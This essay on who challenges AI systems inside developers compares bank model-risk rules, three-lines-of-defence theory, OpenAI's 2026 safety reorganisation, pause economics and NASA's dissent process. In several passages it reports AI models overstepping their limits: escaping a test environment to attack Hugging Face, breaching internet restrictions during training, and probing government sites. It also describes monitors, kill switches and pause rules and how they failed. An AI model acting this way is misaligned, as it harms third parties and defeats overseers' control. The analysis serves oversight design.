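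In April the agencies promised a joint request for information "in the near future" on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems, but it has probably not appeared. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described it as a plan in June. The law firm Steptoe doesn't mention it in a November review of recent regulation, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports an FDIC request that mentions agentic AI but concerns the agency's examinations of banks' technology.

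Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that US regulators have already been asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether they can trace the agents' decisions and how they would shut the agents down.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, gives examiners a framework for supervising banks' use of AI. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence in general. Internal audit and independent challenge share one of the framework's sixteen components, but Steptoe stresses that the document creates no new requirements and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that banks may classify a system's risk by its possible consequences, how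 much agency they give it and how closely humans oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple agent that can move customers' money may therefore deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that drafts internal memos.

Britain and Canada define models more broadly. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, published its model risk principles as SS1/23 in 2023, and they took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, and they cover models with qualitative as well as numerical outputs. The regulator also expects each bank to make a senior manager accountable for its handling of model risk, so there is a specific person to approach when a challenge has no effect.

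Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods. A bank's chatbot could therefore count as a model in Canada but fall outside SR 26-2 in the United States.

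### What carries over to AI models

The conditions for effective challenge apply easily to AI systems because they are mostly about people. The man who tested refund disputes at the appliance chain clearly had the competence to find a problem. His manager could still weaken his incentives by paying him a bonus when updates launch on time, or remove his influence by letting the product team ignore him. An AI developer could also apply the 2011 test of influence by listing the models it has changed, or declined to use in some way, because of an internal review.

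Some of the banks' methods can also be used for AI systems. Under the 2011 guidance, banks that adjust a model should test the original and adjusted versions against the same real outcomes. The appliance chain could run both versions of its AI model on last month's customer messages and read the conversations where their replies differ. Banks should also track overrides, the cases in which staff ignore or change a model's output, because a high rate often means the model needs work. If the chain's staff rewrite half of the model's draft replies before sending them, the challenger has useful evidence without running any new tests.

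Back-testing is much harder to transfer. A VaR model produces a number that the bank can compare with the next day's loss or gain. When a customer complains about a broken washing machine, no single outcome shows whether the AI model's reply was right. The same reply could state the returns policy correctly, insult the customer and promise a refund. The chain can count unauthorised refunds over time, which is a reasonable form of back-testing for that behaviour. But it has to think of each behaviour before it can test for it, and there is no obvious limit to what a language model might do.

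Rare faults are even harder to catch. If an AI model does something seriously harmful in one out of every 10,000 conversations, the chance that 500 independent test conversations all miss it is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 95%. The invented VaR error was easier to catch because it affected the estimate every day.

Bank validators also examine whether a model's design makes sense, which they can do when it rests on a few equations and stated assumptions. A large language model has billions of learned parameters, and reading them doesn't reveal how the model will treat an angry customer. The Federal Reserve recognises a milder version of this difficulty even for models within SR 26-2. When reviewing a model's theory is impractical, the Fed suggests comparing the model with others or using interpretability measures, which help explain a model's outputs.

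Validation may not last long either. Steptoe reports the OCC's concern that a one-time check may be insufficient for systems whose outputs vary, or whose behaviour changes with new prompts, model updates or vendor changes. Banks already have to monitor models after approval, but they can control changes to the code of a model they built. The appliance chain might not learn that its vendor has changed the model until customers start quoting a new returns policy.

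AI agents can act before anyone reviews their decisions. A trader misled by a VaR model still has to place the order, whereas an agent with permission to issue refunds can send money by mistake on its own. A monthly model review can't stop such a payment, however competent and senior the reviewers are. For higher-risk uses, Steptoe advises banks to consider whether their staff have the information, authority and practical ability to step in before an action takes effect.

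## Who can hold the role, and how independent each one is

A bank usually gives the job of challenging a model to a validation team. AI developers and deployers have more options. They can put safety specialists inside a product team, set up a separate safety team, or convene a committee of managers from several departments. They can also use on-call responders, the engineers who deal with incidents at any hour. A board committee can do part of the job, as can specialists who use the system, such as doctors who receive its advice about patients. The table describes typical arrangements, but organisations differ.

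| Who | What they see | Whom they report to | What they can do | How they usually fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff inside a product team | Early designs, test results and daily changes | The product manager | Fix a problem themselves or persuade a colleague to | They soften objections that would delay their own team |
| Separate safety or validation team | Nearly finished models, and whatever the builders share | A head of safety or risk | Run its own tests, recommend changes and sometimes withhold approval | It arrives late or lacks information |
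| Cross-functional committee | Summaries that other people prepare | The chief executive or other senior leaders | Weigh risks from several departments and make a recommendation | Members defer to each other, or leaders overrule them |
| On-call responders | Alerts, logs and complaints from a live system | An engineering or security manager | Contain an incident, within limits set in advance | They restore the service and leave the cause in place |
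| Board committee | Reports from executives and auditors | The full board | Question executives and press for changes | It meets rarely and hears mostly from executives |
| Specialists on the user's side, such as clinicians | Real cases and how they turn out | Managers at the hospital or other deployer | Disregard a wrong output and report it | They are short of time, come to trust the system, or have nobody to tell |

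Safety staff inside a product team hear about problems early and can often get them fixed without a meeting. At the appliance chain, one of them could have added refund disputes to the tests before anyone chose a launch date. But she would work every day with the people whose launch she might delay, and her manager would be responsible for meeting the date.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a cross-functional committee of internal leaders. It recommends safeguards under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks from its models. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that the group also evaluates risk levels and thresholds.

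A committee can only review the cases that reach it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves from there to customers. The company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. If the people who want to advance a model also decide which conclusions go to the group, the group could miss the hard cases, however well it reviews the easy ones.

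On-call responders get evidence that nobody had before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, says the first warning may come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Response teams then investigate and, if necessary, contain the incident. The company promises longer-term fixes for root causes, but it holds a retrospective only "if needed". Tired engineers have good reasons to skip the retrospective, even though it is often the best chance to ask whether the system should have been running at all.

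Ordinary use can reveal problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model it had trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring before it let some staff use the model again.

OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its board's Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. Boards are the only candidates in the table that can replace a chief executive. However, Schuett points out that outside directors work part-time and rely heavily on executives for information, so they need an independent ally inside the company.

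Clinicians have almost the opposite difficulty. They see what happens to patients, but each sees only a few cases. Suppose a hospital's model gives dangerous advice in one case in 200, and each doctor handles 20 cases a month. Each doctor would see about one such error every ten months and could easily dismiss it as bad luck. Fifty doctors together would see about five a month. If they recognise and report these errors, a hospital that pools the reports can notice a pattern that no single doctor would.

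### Where the three lines put them

Schuett puts product managers and research leads in the first line and gives ultimate responsibility for their risks to an executive, such as the chief technology officer. He advises against splitting that responsibility between several executives, because that can dilute it. He has a chief risk officer lead the second line.

By this logic, safety staff who answer to a product manager belong to the first line, even if their job titles suggest oversight. On-call engineers do too, because they help run the system. A separate validation team belongs to the second line. A cross-functional committee may contain people from both, so it matters who has the deciding vote. The board sits above all three lines.

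A clinician is in the hospital's first line because she treats patients and manages the risks of doing so. She is outside the company that built the model, which makes her independent of the company but also easy for it to ignore.

Schuett thinks developers should arguably avoid putting their safety researchers in the second line, and notes that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management. A researcher who studies why models deceive people, for example, may never have agreed to contest product launches. Schuett would prefer large technology companies to widen the duties of their existing risk teams, although in 2022 those teams dealt mostly with business risks such as lawsuits. Smaller AI laboratories usually had no risk team.

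The separation can also fail in ways that aren't visible on an organisation chart. Schuett summarises a 2015 critique by Arndorfer and Minto, who found that second-line staff were often too close to profit-seeking colleagues and lacked the skills to challenge them. He also cites Zhivitskaya, who warned that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. A validation team could sincerely report that it had reviewed every test it received, without knowing that the first line had withheld others.

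### Four things to check

"Independent" is a vague word, so it's easier to check who appoints, pays and removes a challenger, whether her pay depends on launches, whether she helped build the system, and whether she can reach the board directly.

**Appointment, pay and removal.** An outsider can ask who signed the challenger's contract, who writes her performance review and who could dismiss her. If the head of product does all three, she needs unusual courage to oppose that person. Requiring the board's consent to remove the head of safety would help, but an executive can also weaken a challenger by cutting her budget or moving her staff, so it's worth comparing her budget and staffing before and after her last serious objection.

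Challengers' pay can depend on launches through bonuses and, less obviously, through shares. If a challenger owns $2 million of her employer's stock and expects a delayed launch to lower its price by 1%, an objection that delays the launch would cost her $20,000 on paper, even if her bonus has nothing to do with launches. Shares can also encourage caution, since a disaster would cost her far more, but a disaster is less certain than the delay. Paying challengers only in cash would remove this incentive, though it would make the job less attractive than an engineer's.

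Bank supervisors generally want reviewers who didn't develop the model. This is hard to arrange at an AI developer, because safety specialists often create the methods that make a model behave well. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the work of Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems until July, covered both model alignment (shaping a model to act as its developer intends) and evaluations for dangerous capabilities. Different people in his department may have done the two jobs, and the names on the training and evaluation records would show whether they did.

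A challenger can also lose this kind of independence by helping with the work they are meant to challenge. If the man at the appliance chain writes the new rule for refund disputes, someone else should test it, because he will probably try the conversations he had in mind when he wrote it.

**A direct route to the board.** Schuett recommends that the chief risk officer report to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive. How often the challenger met the committee last year without other executives present, and whether she could add items to its agenda, would be better evidence that this route is used than a line on an organisation chart. The route isn't direct if an executive edits her papers before the committee sees them.

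A challenger can pass some of these checks and fail others. The clinician passes three with respect to the developer, which doesn't employ her, doesn't pay her for launches and didn't ask her to build the model. But she has no route to its board, and may not even have contact details for someone who could change the model.

### What the bank studies found

Two studies of American banks tested whether a risk officer's rank and reporting line were associated with better results. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli examined about seventy large, listed bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk function was. The index included whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with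 the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and lower tail risk (exposure to rare but very large losses) during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next. Relative pay is a clever measure because high relative pay costs a company more than a title does.

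*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, 2012) compares US banks' share returns and return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' money) during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or elsewhere. More familiar measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly had no clear link with performance, and were sometimes linked to worse performance.

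Neither result shows that changing the reporting line would make a bank safer. A cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid reckless loans, so the bank might have done just as well without the officer.

An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Of 100 cautious banks, 80 have a powerful risk officer, and of 100 reckless banks, 20 do. In a crisis, 10% of the cautious banks and 30% of the reckless ones fail, and the officers make no difference. Among the 100 banks with a powerful officer, 14 fail (8 cautious and 6 reckless). Among the 100 without one, 26 fail (2 cautious and 24 reckless), so the officers appear to cut failures almost by half.

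Ellul and Yerramilli used the previous year's score, which made it less likely that a bank's losses had caused its low score. But a new chief executive could change both the risk officer's standing and the bank's lending over several years. A more convincing test would need some banks to change their reporting lines for a reason unrelated to their appetite for risk, such as a new rule that applied only to banks above a certain size.

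The studies also measured positions and pay, so they can't show how often a risk officer objected or whether anyone listened. JPMorgan's separate review group would have looked sound on an organisation chart in January 2012. Share returns show how a bank's owners fared, but its customers and the public can fare differently.

This last point matters more for AI developers, because much of the harm from a model could fall on people who own no shares in the company. Schuett gives other reasons to doubt that findings from other industries apply to AI companies, including their focus on research and the wide range of risks from a general-purpose technology. The bank studies suggest that it is worth giving challengers senior rank and a route to the board, especially as neither costs much. They provide little evidence on whether challengers should work separately from the builders or among them.

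### OpenAI's Preparedness team

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's reorganisation of its safety work started a public dispute about that choice. Its Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain those risks.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) relays a Wired report of 10 July about a staff memo from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving, and Saachi Jain would replace him as interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. Stan counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI has put its safety organisation under a research lead.

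In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in separate teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risks, according to Engadget's summary of the report, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. Engadget also mentions staff cuts, but The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) found that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

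OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web and ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The Next Web added the denial to its article on 18 August, admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times hadn't withdrawn its report.

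According to both accounts, senior people are responsible for separate subjects, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Three specialists in different departments would be a team in any useful sense if they shared a budget, met weekly and reported jointly on each model, but calling them a team would mean little if they shared only a manager. The published statements don't show which description fits.

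Mark Chen argued for moving safety closer to research. In the memo that PYMNTS quotes, he wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that this work needed an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. A specialist who joins a project in its first week can change the training data, but one who first sees the model a week before launch can probably only ask for a delay. The Next Web adds that a central team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them.

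The best argument for a separate team is that someone has to judge the whole model. Suppose one specialist rates a model's hacking skills as worrying but manageable, and another says the same about its ability to work for days without supervision. Both could be right about their own subject, yet a model that can hack for days without supervision may be far more dangerous than either specialist thought. A separate team also lets regulators and staff know whom to hold responsible for the overall judgement. Jain could make that judgement under the new arrangement, if she has the time and enough staff of her own.

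Under the July arrangement, she reported to Glaese, an executive responsible for both research and safety. Glaese may be willing to delay her own department's models, but she would have to weigh each delay against her own research goals. The EU's Code of Practice describes an arrangement that avoids this conflict, in which the executive who supports and monitors risk work doesn't also run research or products. OpenAI could still meet the Code by giving that role to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer.

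An interim head of safety who wants the permanent job may need the approval of the executives whose launches she is supposed to question. The spokesperson's statement in August didn't use the word "interim", so OpenAI may have confirmed Jain in the post by then.

Turnover may have weakened the safety staff's influence regardless of structure. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures of Heidecke, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, chief futurist Joshua Achiam, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. One Axios source saw the wider executive departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders. Even if that is fair, a new challenger needs time to learn which colleagues will listen and which test results to distrust.

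Events that summer don't show which design works better. In July, while the Preparedness team still existed, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In early August, after the team's reported break-up, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's cyber capabilities. The attack itself was a strong reason for caution, and the old team may have done much of the work behind the August decision, so the sequence doesn't show that embedded specialists did better. The Next Web also warns against reading too much into the timing, since OpenAI hadn't said who decided on the slowdown.

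A company can use more than one design. Suppose embedded specialists see 90% of real problems but raise only half of those, because objecting is uncomfortable. If managers hear 70% of what the specialists raise and act on 60% of what they hear, about 19% of problems get corrected. Suppose a separate team sees only 60% of problems but raises 90% of those, and managers hear 60% of what it raises and act on 60% of what they hear. That team also gets about 19% corrected. If one group's success on a problem didn't affect the other's chances, the two together would get about 35% of problems corrected.

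A second group adds less if it reports to the same executive as the specialists. A small group that reports to the board's safety committee and rechecks a sample of the specialists' conclusions would probably add more than a larger one under the head of research.

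## The authority to delay, change or stop a system

Suppose the challenger at the appliance chain reports to the board, owns no shares in the company and has proof that the new model promises refunds it shouldn't, but the product team still wants to launch on Monday. The company's decision rights determine whether the team can go ahead. They could give the challenger anything from a chance to comment to the power to switch the model off.

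### Six forms of authority

| Form | What the challenger can do | If nobody responds | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Tell the product team about a problem | The launch goes ahead | The challenger, to the team |
| Right to a written reply | Make the team explain in writing why it is going ahead | The launch goes ahead, but the missing reply is on record | The challenger, though the team must give reasons |
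| Escalation | Take the dispute to someone senior to the team | The launch usually goes ahead | The challenger, to a more senior person |
| Required approval | Withhold a signature | The launch waits | The team, to the challenger |
| Veto | Forbid a launch or order a stop | The ban stands | The team, to the challenger or someone who can overrule him |
| Automatic stop | Help set the conditions that halt the system | The system stays off | Whoever wants to run it |

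This ranking is approximate. The appliance chain requires the compliance reviewer's approval, but she can withhold it only over something on her list. A veto may be weaker than a right to a written reply if the chief executive lifts it whenever a product manager complains. The right to a reply can matter because a manager who would ignore a memo may hesitate to sign a statement that he knew about the refund promises and launched anyway.

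The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the chain considers 20 updates in a year, of which 11 are clearly fine, one is clearly bad and eight are uncertain. If the challenger can only advise, the product team will probably launch 19. If the team needs his approval, 11 go ahead on time and eight wait for more tests. If two of those eight have a serious fault, requiring approval has kept two bad updates from customers and delayed six good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a delay does compared with a bad update.

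### When a pause is worth its cost

Let C be the cost of a pause, H the harm that the pause would avert, and p the probability that the harm happens without it. Carrying on has an expected cost of p × H. Pausing costs C whether or not the danger was real. So a pause is cheaper on average when

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C/H.

If a pause costs $100,000 and would avert a harm of $20 million, the threshold for pausing is a 0.5% probability of harm (100,000 / 20,000,000). At that probability, the company would on average spend $20 million on 200 pauses to avert one $20 million harm. A challenger could therefore be wrong 199 times out of 200 and still break even, though her colleagues might see those 199 pauses as mistakes.

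The rule assumes that the pause always prevents the harm. If the pause works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 1%. The rule also assumes that the company can put a price on the harm, which is difficult if people might die, and that one loss of $20 million is no worse than 200 losses of $100,000. A company should pause at a lower probability if the large loss would bankrupt it. It should also do so if it expects to learn something during the pause, because the rule leaves out the value of that information.

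p is the hardest quantity to estimate. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.3% chance from a 0.8% chance when a model does something new, yet the rule leads to opposite actions in the two cases. The rule is still useful because it shows that "probably harmless" is a poor reason to continue when the possible harm is 200 times the loss from stopping.

A longer pause needs stronger evidence to justify it. If a pause costs $10,000 an hour, stopping for one hour makes sense at a probability above 0.05%, but stopping for ten days costs $2.4 million and needs a probability above 12%. Thin evidence can therefore justify stopping immediately without justifying a long pause. A smaller measure may also be enough. The appliance chain could launch the update and pass only refund disputes to its staff, which would cost much less than delaying the whole update.

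People also disagree about pauses because they face different costs. If the company would pay only $5 million of the $20 million harm and customers would bear the rest, the company's own threshold for pausing is a 2% chance of harm. Between 0.5% and 2%, the company would gain by carrying on, but the company and its customers together would lose. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may have an even higher threshold, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to that manager.

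Competition increases what a developer loses by pausing, because it may fall behind one that doesn't pause. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before they cross each new capability threshold, partly so that careful companies aren't at a commercial disadvantage, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). If every leading developer had to meet the same standard, each would lose less by waiting, so a pause would make sense at a lower probability of harm.

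### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI introduced a rule for urgent pauses after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Automated monitors examine what a model does with its tools and any of its reasoning they can read. OpenAI's technical report on the incident sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as a model breaking through a critical security boundary, page responders at any hour, who can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

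A responder who is still unsure after half an hour should therefore stop the model. If she could only advise, the model would keep running while she was unsure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the rule covers reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and evaluations, when these use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, OpenAI extended the rule to all tool use by Astra, a more capable model then in development.

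The 30-minute rule doesn't require anyone to estimate p, which is sensible when an alert arrives in the middle of the night. But whether the rule is worth its cost still depends on how many unresolved alerts are real. With the costs in the earlier example, pausing is clearly right if one in 50 is real (p = 2%). If only one in 1,000 is real, the company would spend $100 million on pauses to avert $20 million of harm. OpenAI's real costs could be very different, and it hasn't published the share of its severe alerts that turn out to be false.

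OpenAI's wording leaves some room for inaction. Responders "have the option" to end an experiment, and teams are expected to pause, but OpenAI has published no consequence for teams that don't. Notifying staff within the first 30 minutes is also only a goal. A model could run for an hour after the first sign of trouble without anyone missing a deadline.

The company acknowledged in the same report that it still had to clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. The authority to approve a restart should be assigned as carefully as the authority to stop, because if the researcher who owns a paused experiment can restart it alone, the responder can delay it only briefly.

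### The September run that didn't stop

On 20 September 2026, a research model in training found a gap in the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, so the alert quickly reached someone who could act on it.

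But the run continued until someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI said the run hadn't stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". If the alert was severe enough for the 30-minute rule, the teams missed the deadline by a wide margin. One possible explanation is that responders expected the system to stop dangerous runs automatically, so they took the lack of an automatic stop as a sign that this run wasn't dangerous. An automatic stop can therefore weaken human authority if nobody has told staff what to do when it fails.

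In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that every research job must contact for permission to get output from a model. Once Control Room receives an instruction to stop a job, it cuts off the job's output within 35 seconds, without relying on the job's own code. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, adds that a job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests.

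These two defaults go further than the 30-minute rule, because a researcher has to justify an agent's work before it begins, and research stops if a safety service breaks rather than continuing unsupervised. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the second default initially covered only research on frontier models, with other research due to follow within days. The monitor, itself an AI model, can also order a stop without waiting for a person.

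The 35 seconds start only when the shutdown order is given. In September, OpenAI took much longer than that to go from the alert to the shutdown, so Control Room would have helped mainly if the monitor had been able to give the order itself or the responder had known that she should. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed independent test results or how often it has used the system to end a job.

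### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI, responders can stop an experiment, but the Safety Advisory Group can only advise leadership on whether to release a model. Before giving that advice, the group reviews reports on the model and its safeguards and assesses the remaining risk, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. OpenAI told governments in its *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) that the committee can delay a release until its members' safety concerns are resolved. This is effectively a veto, but the statement mentions only releases. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a veto over releases would not have covered it.

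Some of OpenAI's rules leave the company considerable discretion. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. But the company decides what is acceptable, and it uses recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts only "as available and appropriate". The November policy also makes review by the group optional. OpenAI could close both gaps in review by listing the cases that must go to the group, such as any model that may have reached its highest risk level.

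OpenAI's chain of authority may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that most of the document treated as hypothetical in 2023.

Anthropic (2023) set out its rules on severe risks from its models in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has revised many times since. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. If they wanted to go ahead, they first had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people without shares in Anthropic who can appoint some of its directors. The trustees would have had time to object,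 but under this rule the chief executive and the officer didn't need their consent.

Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy in February 2026, so this chain may no longer apply in full. In April it clarified that it may pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require one. This permits a pause but leaves the burden of proof on whoever wants one. Later that month Anthropic gave the trust regular briefings, the right to request an outside review of its risk reports, and the power to approve the reviewers. These changes will give the trustees better information but don't let them hold back a model.

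Both companies have had to decide what to do when tests can't settle whether a model is dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said this was getting harder to rule out and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. In August, OpenAI's early tests of Astra couldn't rule out its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which a model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected ones, with little or no human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused all work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements while it continued testing.

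In both cases, doubt alone put an extra duty on the developer, and a challenger did not have to prove that the model was dangerous. However, writing a report is much less burdensome than stopping work. The two thresholds also concern different dangers, so the comparison doesn't show which company is more cautious overall.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's August measures covered much more than Astra. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers. It then restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each job before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. When it announced these measures on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold.

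OpenAI admitted that these measures brought significant costs and delays, and Help Net Security reports an estimate that the expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. The stricter standards could also delay safety research, because safety researchers use the same computers. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved jobs to more secure systems.

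Mia Glaese, whose job at OpenAI covers both research and safety, put the burden of proof on the researchers. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, which calls her Amelia, she said that people couldn't proceed with their work for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements. She was defending a delay to her own department's work, which is modest evidence that the combined role doesn't always favour speed. However, a highly publicised attack had just made caution easier to defend.

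A second pause followed in September, and accounts differ on its cause. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) carries an Associated Press report that OpenAI decided to pause training hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own incident report links the pause to the escape on 20 September. The timing supports TechSpot's account. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* says the pause lasted 11 days, and The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the pause must have begun around 20 September, several days before the public heard of it.

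OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. By 1 October it had disconnected the models in training from the internet, a change outsiders can at least understand. But confidence is a vague condition for a restart. It would have been better to name the tests the new safeguards had to pass and the person who would judge the results.

OpenAI also held back a finished or nearly finished model. In November, it gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. This wording describes a delay, but doesn't show whether OpenAI plans to release the same model, a retrained version or neither.

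It's unclear who made any of these decisions. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as saying of the August measures that "we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", and the company's other public statements don't identify who decided either. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended each pause, or leadership may have acted first and told the group afterwards. The board committee may have used its power to delay GPT-6.1 Astra, or may never have needed to. OpenAI also hasn't said whether anyone argued against the pauses, or whether anyone had asked for one earlier and been refused.

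A company's ability to stop itself doesn't show that its staff can make it stop. Both training pauses followed serious incidents, when executives had their own reasons to act. Better evidence of internal authority would be a pause that a challenger won over a senior executive's objections, before any outsider knew about the problem.

Not all other companies followed. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted in August that Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down. By late September, the heads of both companies had called for slower development across the industry. A chief executive may sincerely want everyone to slow down but believe that a pause by his company alone would mostly help its rivals. An internal challenger would then have to overcome this belief as well as any doubts about her evidence.

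### NASA's technical authority

NASA gives engineers outside a project formal powers over its technical requirements. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent engineering authority responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for a programme's cost or schedule. NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, for safety, and for health and medical matters. Project managers still run their projects, but they can't by themselves waive the requirements these authorities control.

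NASA also has a formal dissent process. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or dissent formally. In a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. A more senior manager then decides, and the dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. The joint account is useful because it shows whether the two sides disagree about the facts or only about how much risk to accept.

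In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They recorded their objections but didn't take the dispute further, partly because the crew could shelter at the International Space Station if the shuttle was too damaged to return. Discovery flew safely that July. This doesn't prove Griffin was right, since a launch with a 2% chance of disaster would usually go well. But the public knows who objected, why, and who accepted the risk, which is much more than it knows about OpenAI's pauses.

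Formal dissent escalates a dispute but doesn't always stop work. A NASA manager may be able to continue at his own risk while senior managers consider the dispute, as long as he informs them. That can be reasonable when a launch is months away, because there is time to settle the dispute before anyone is in danger. It would be much less suitable when an AI agent is already attacking another company's servers. An AI developer could use a joint written account for decisions to release a model, but let on-call staff stop a run first and write the account later.

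### What a veto can cost

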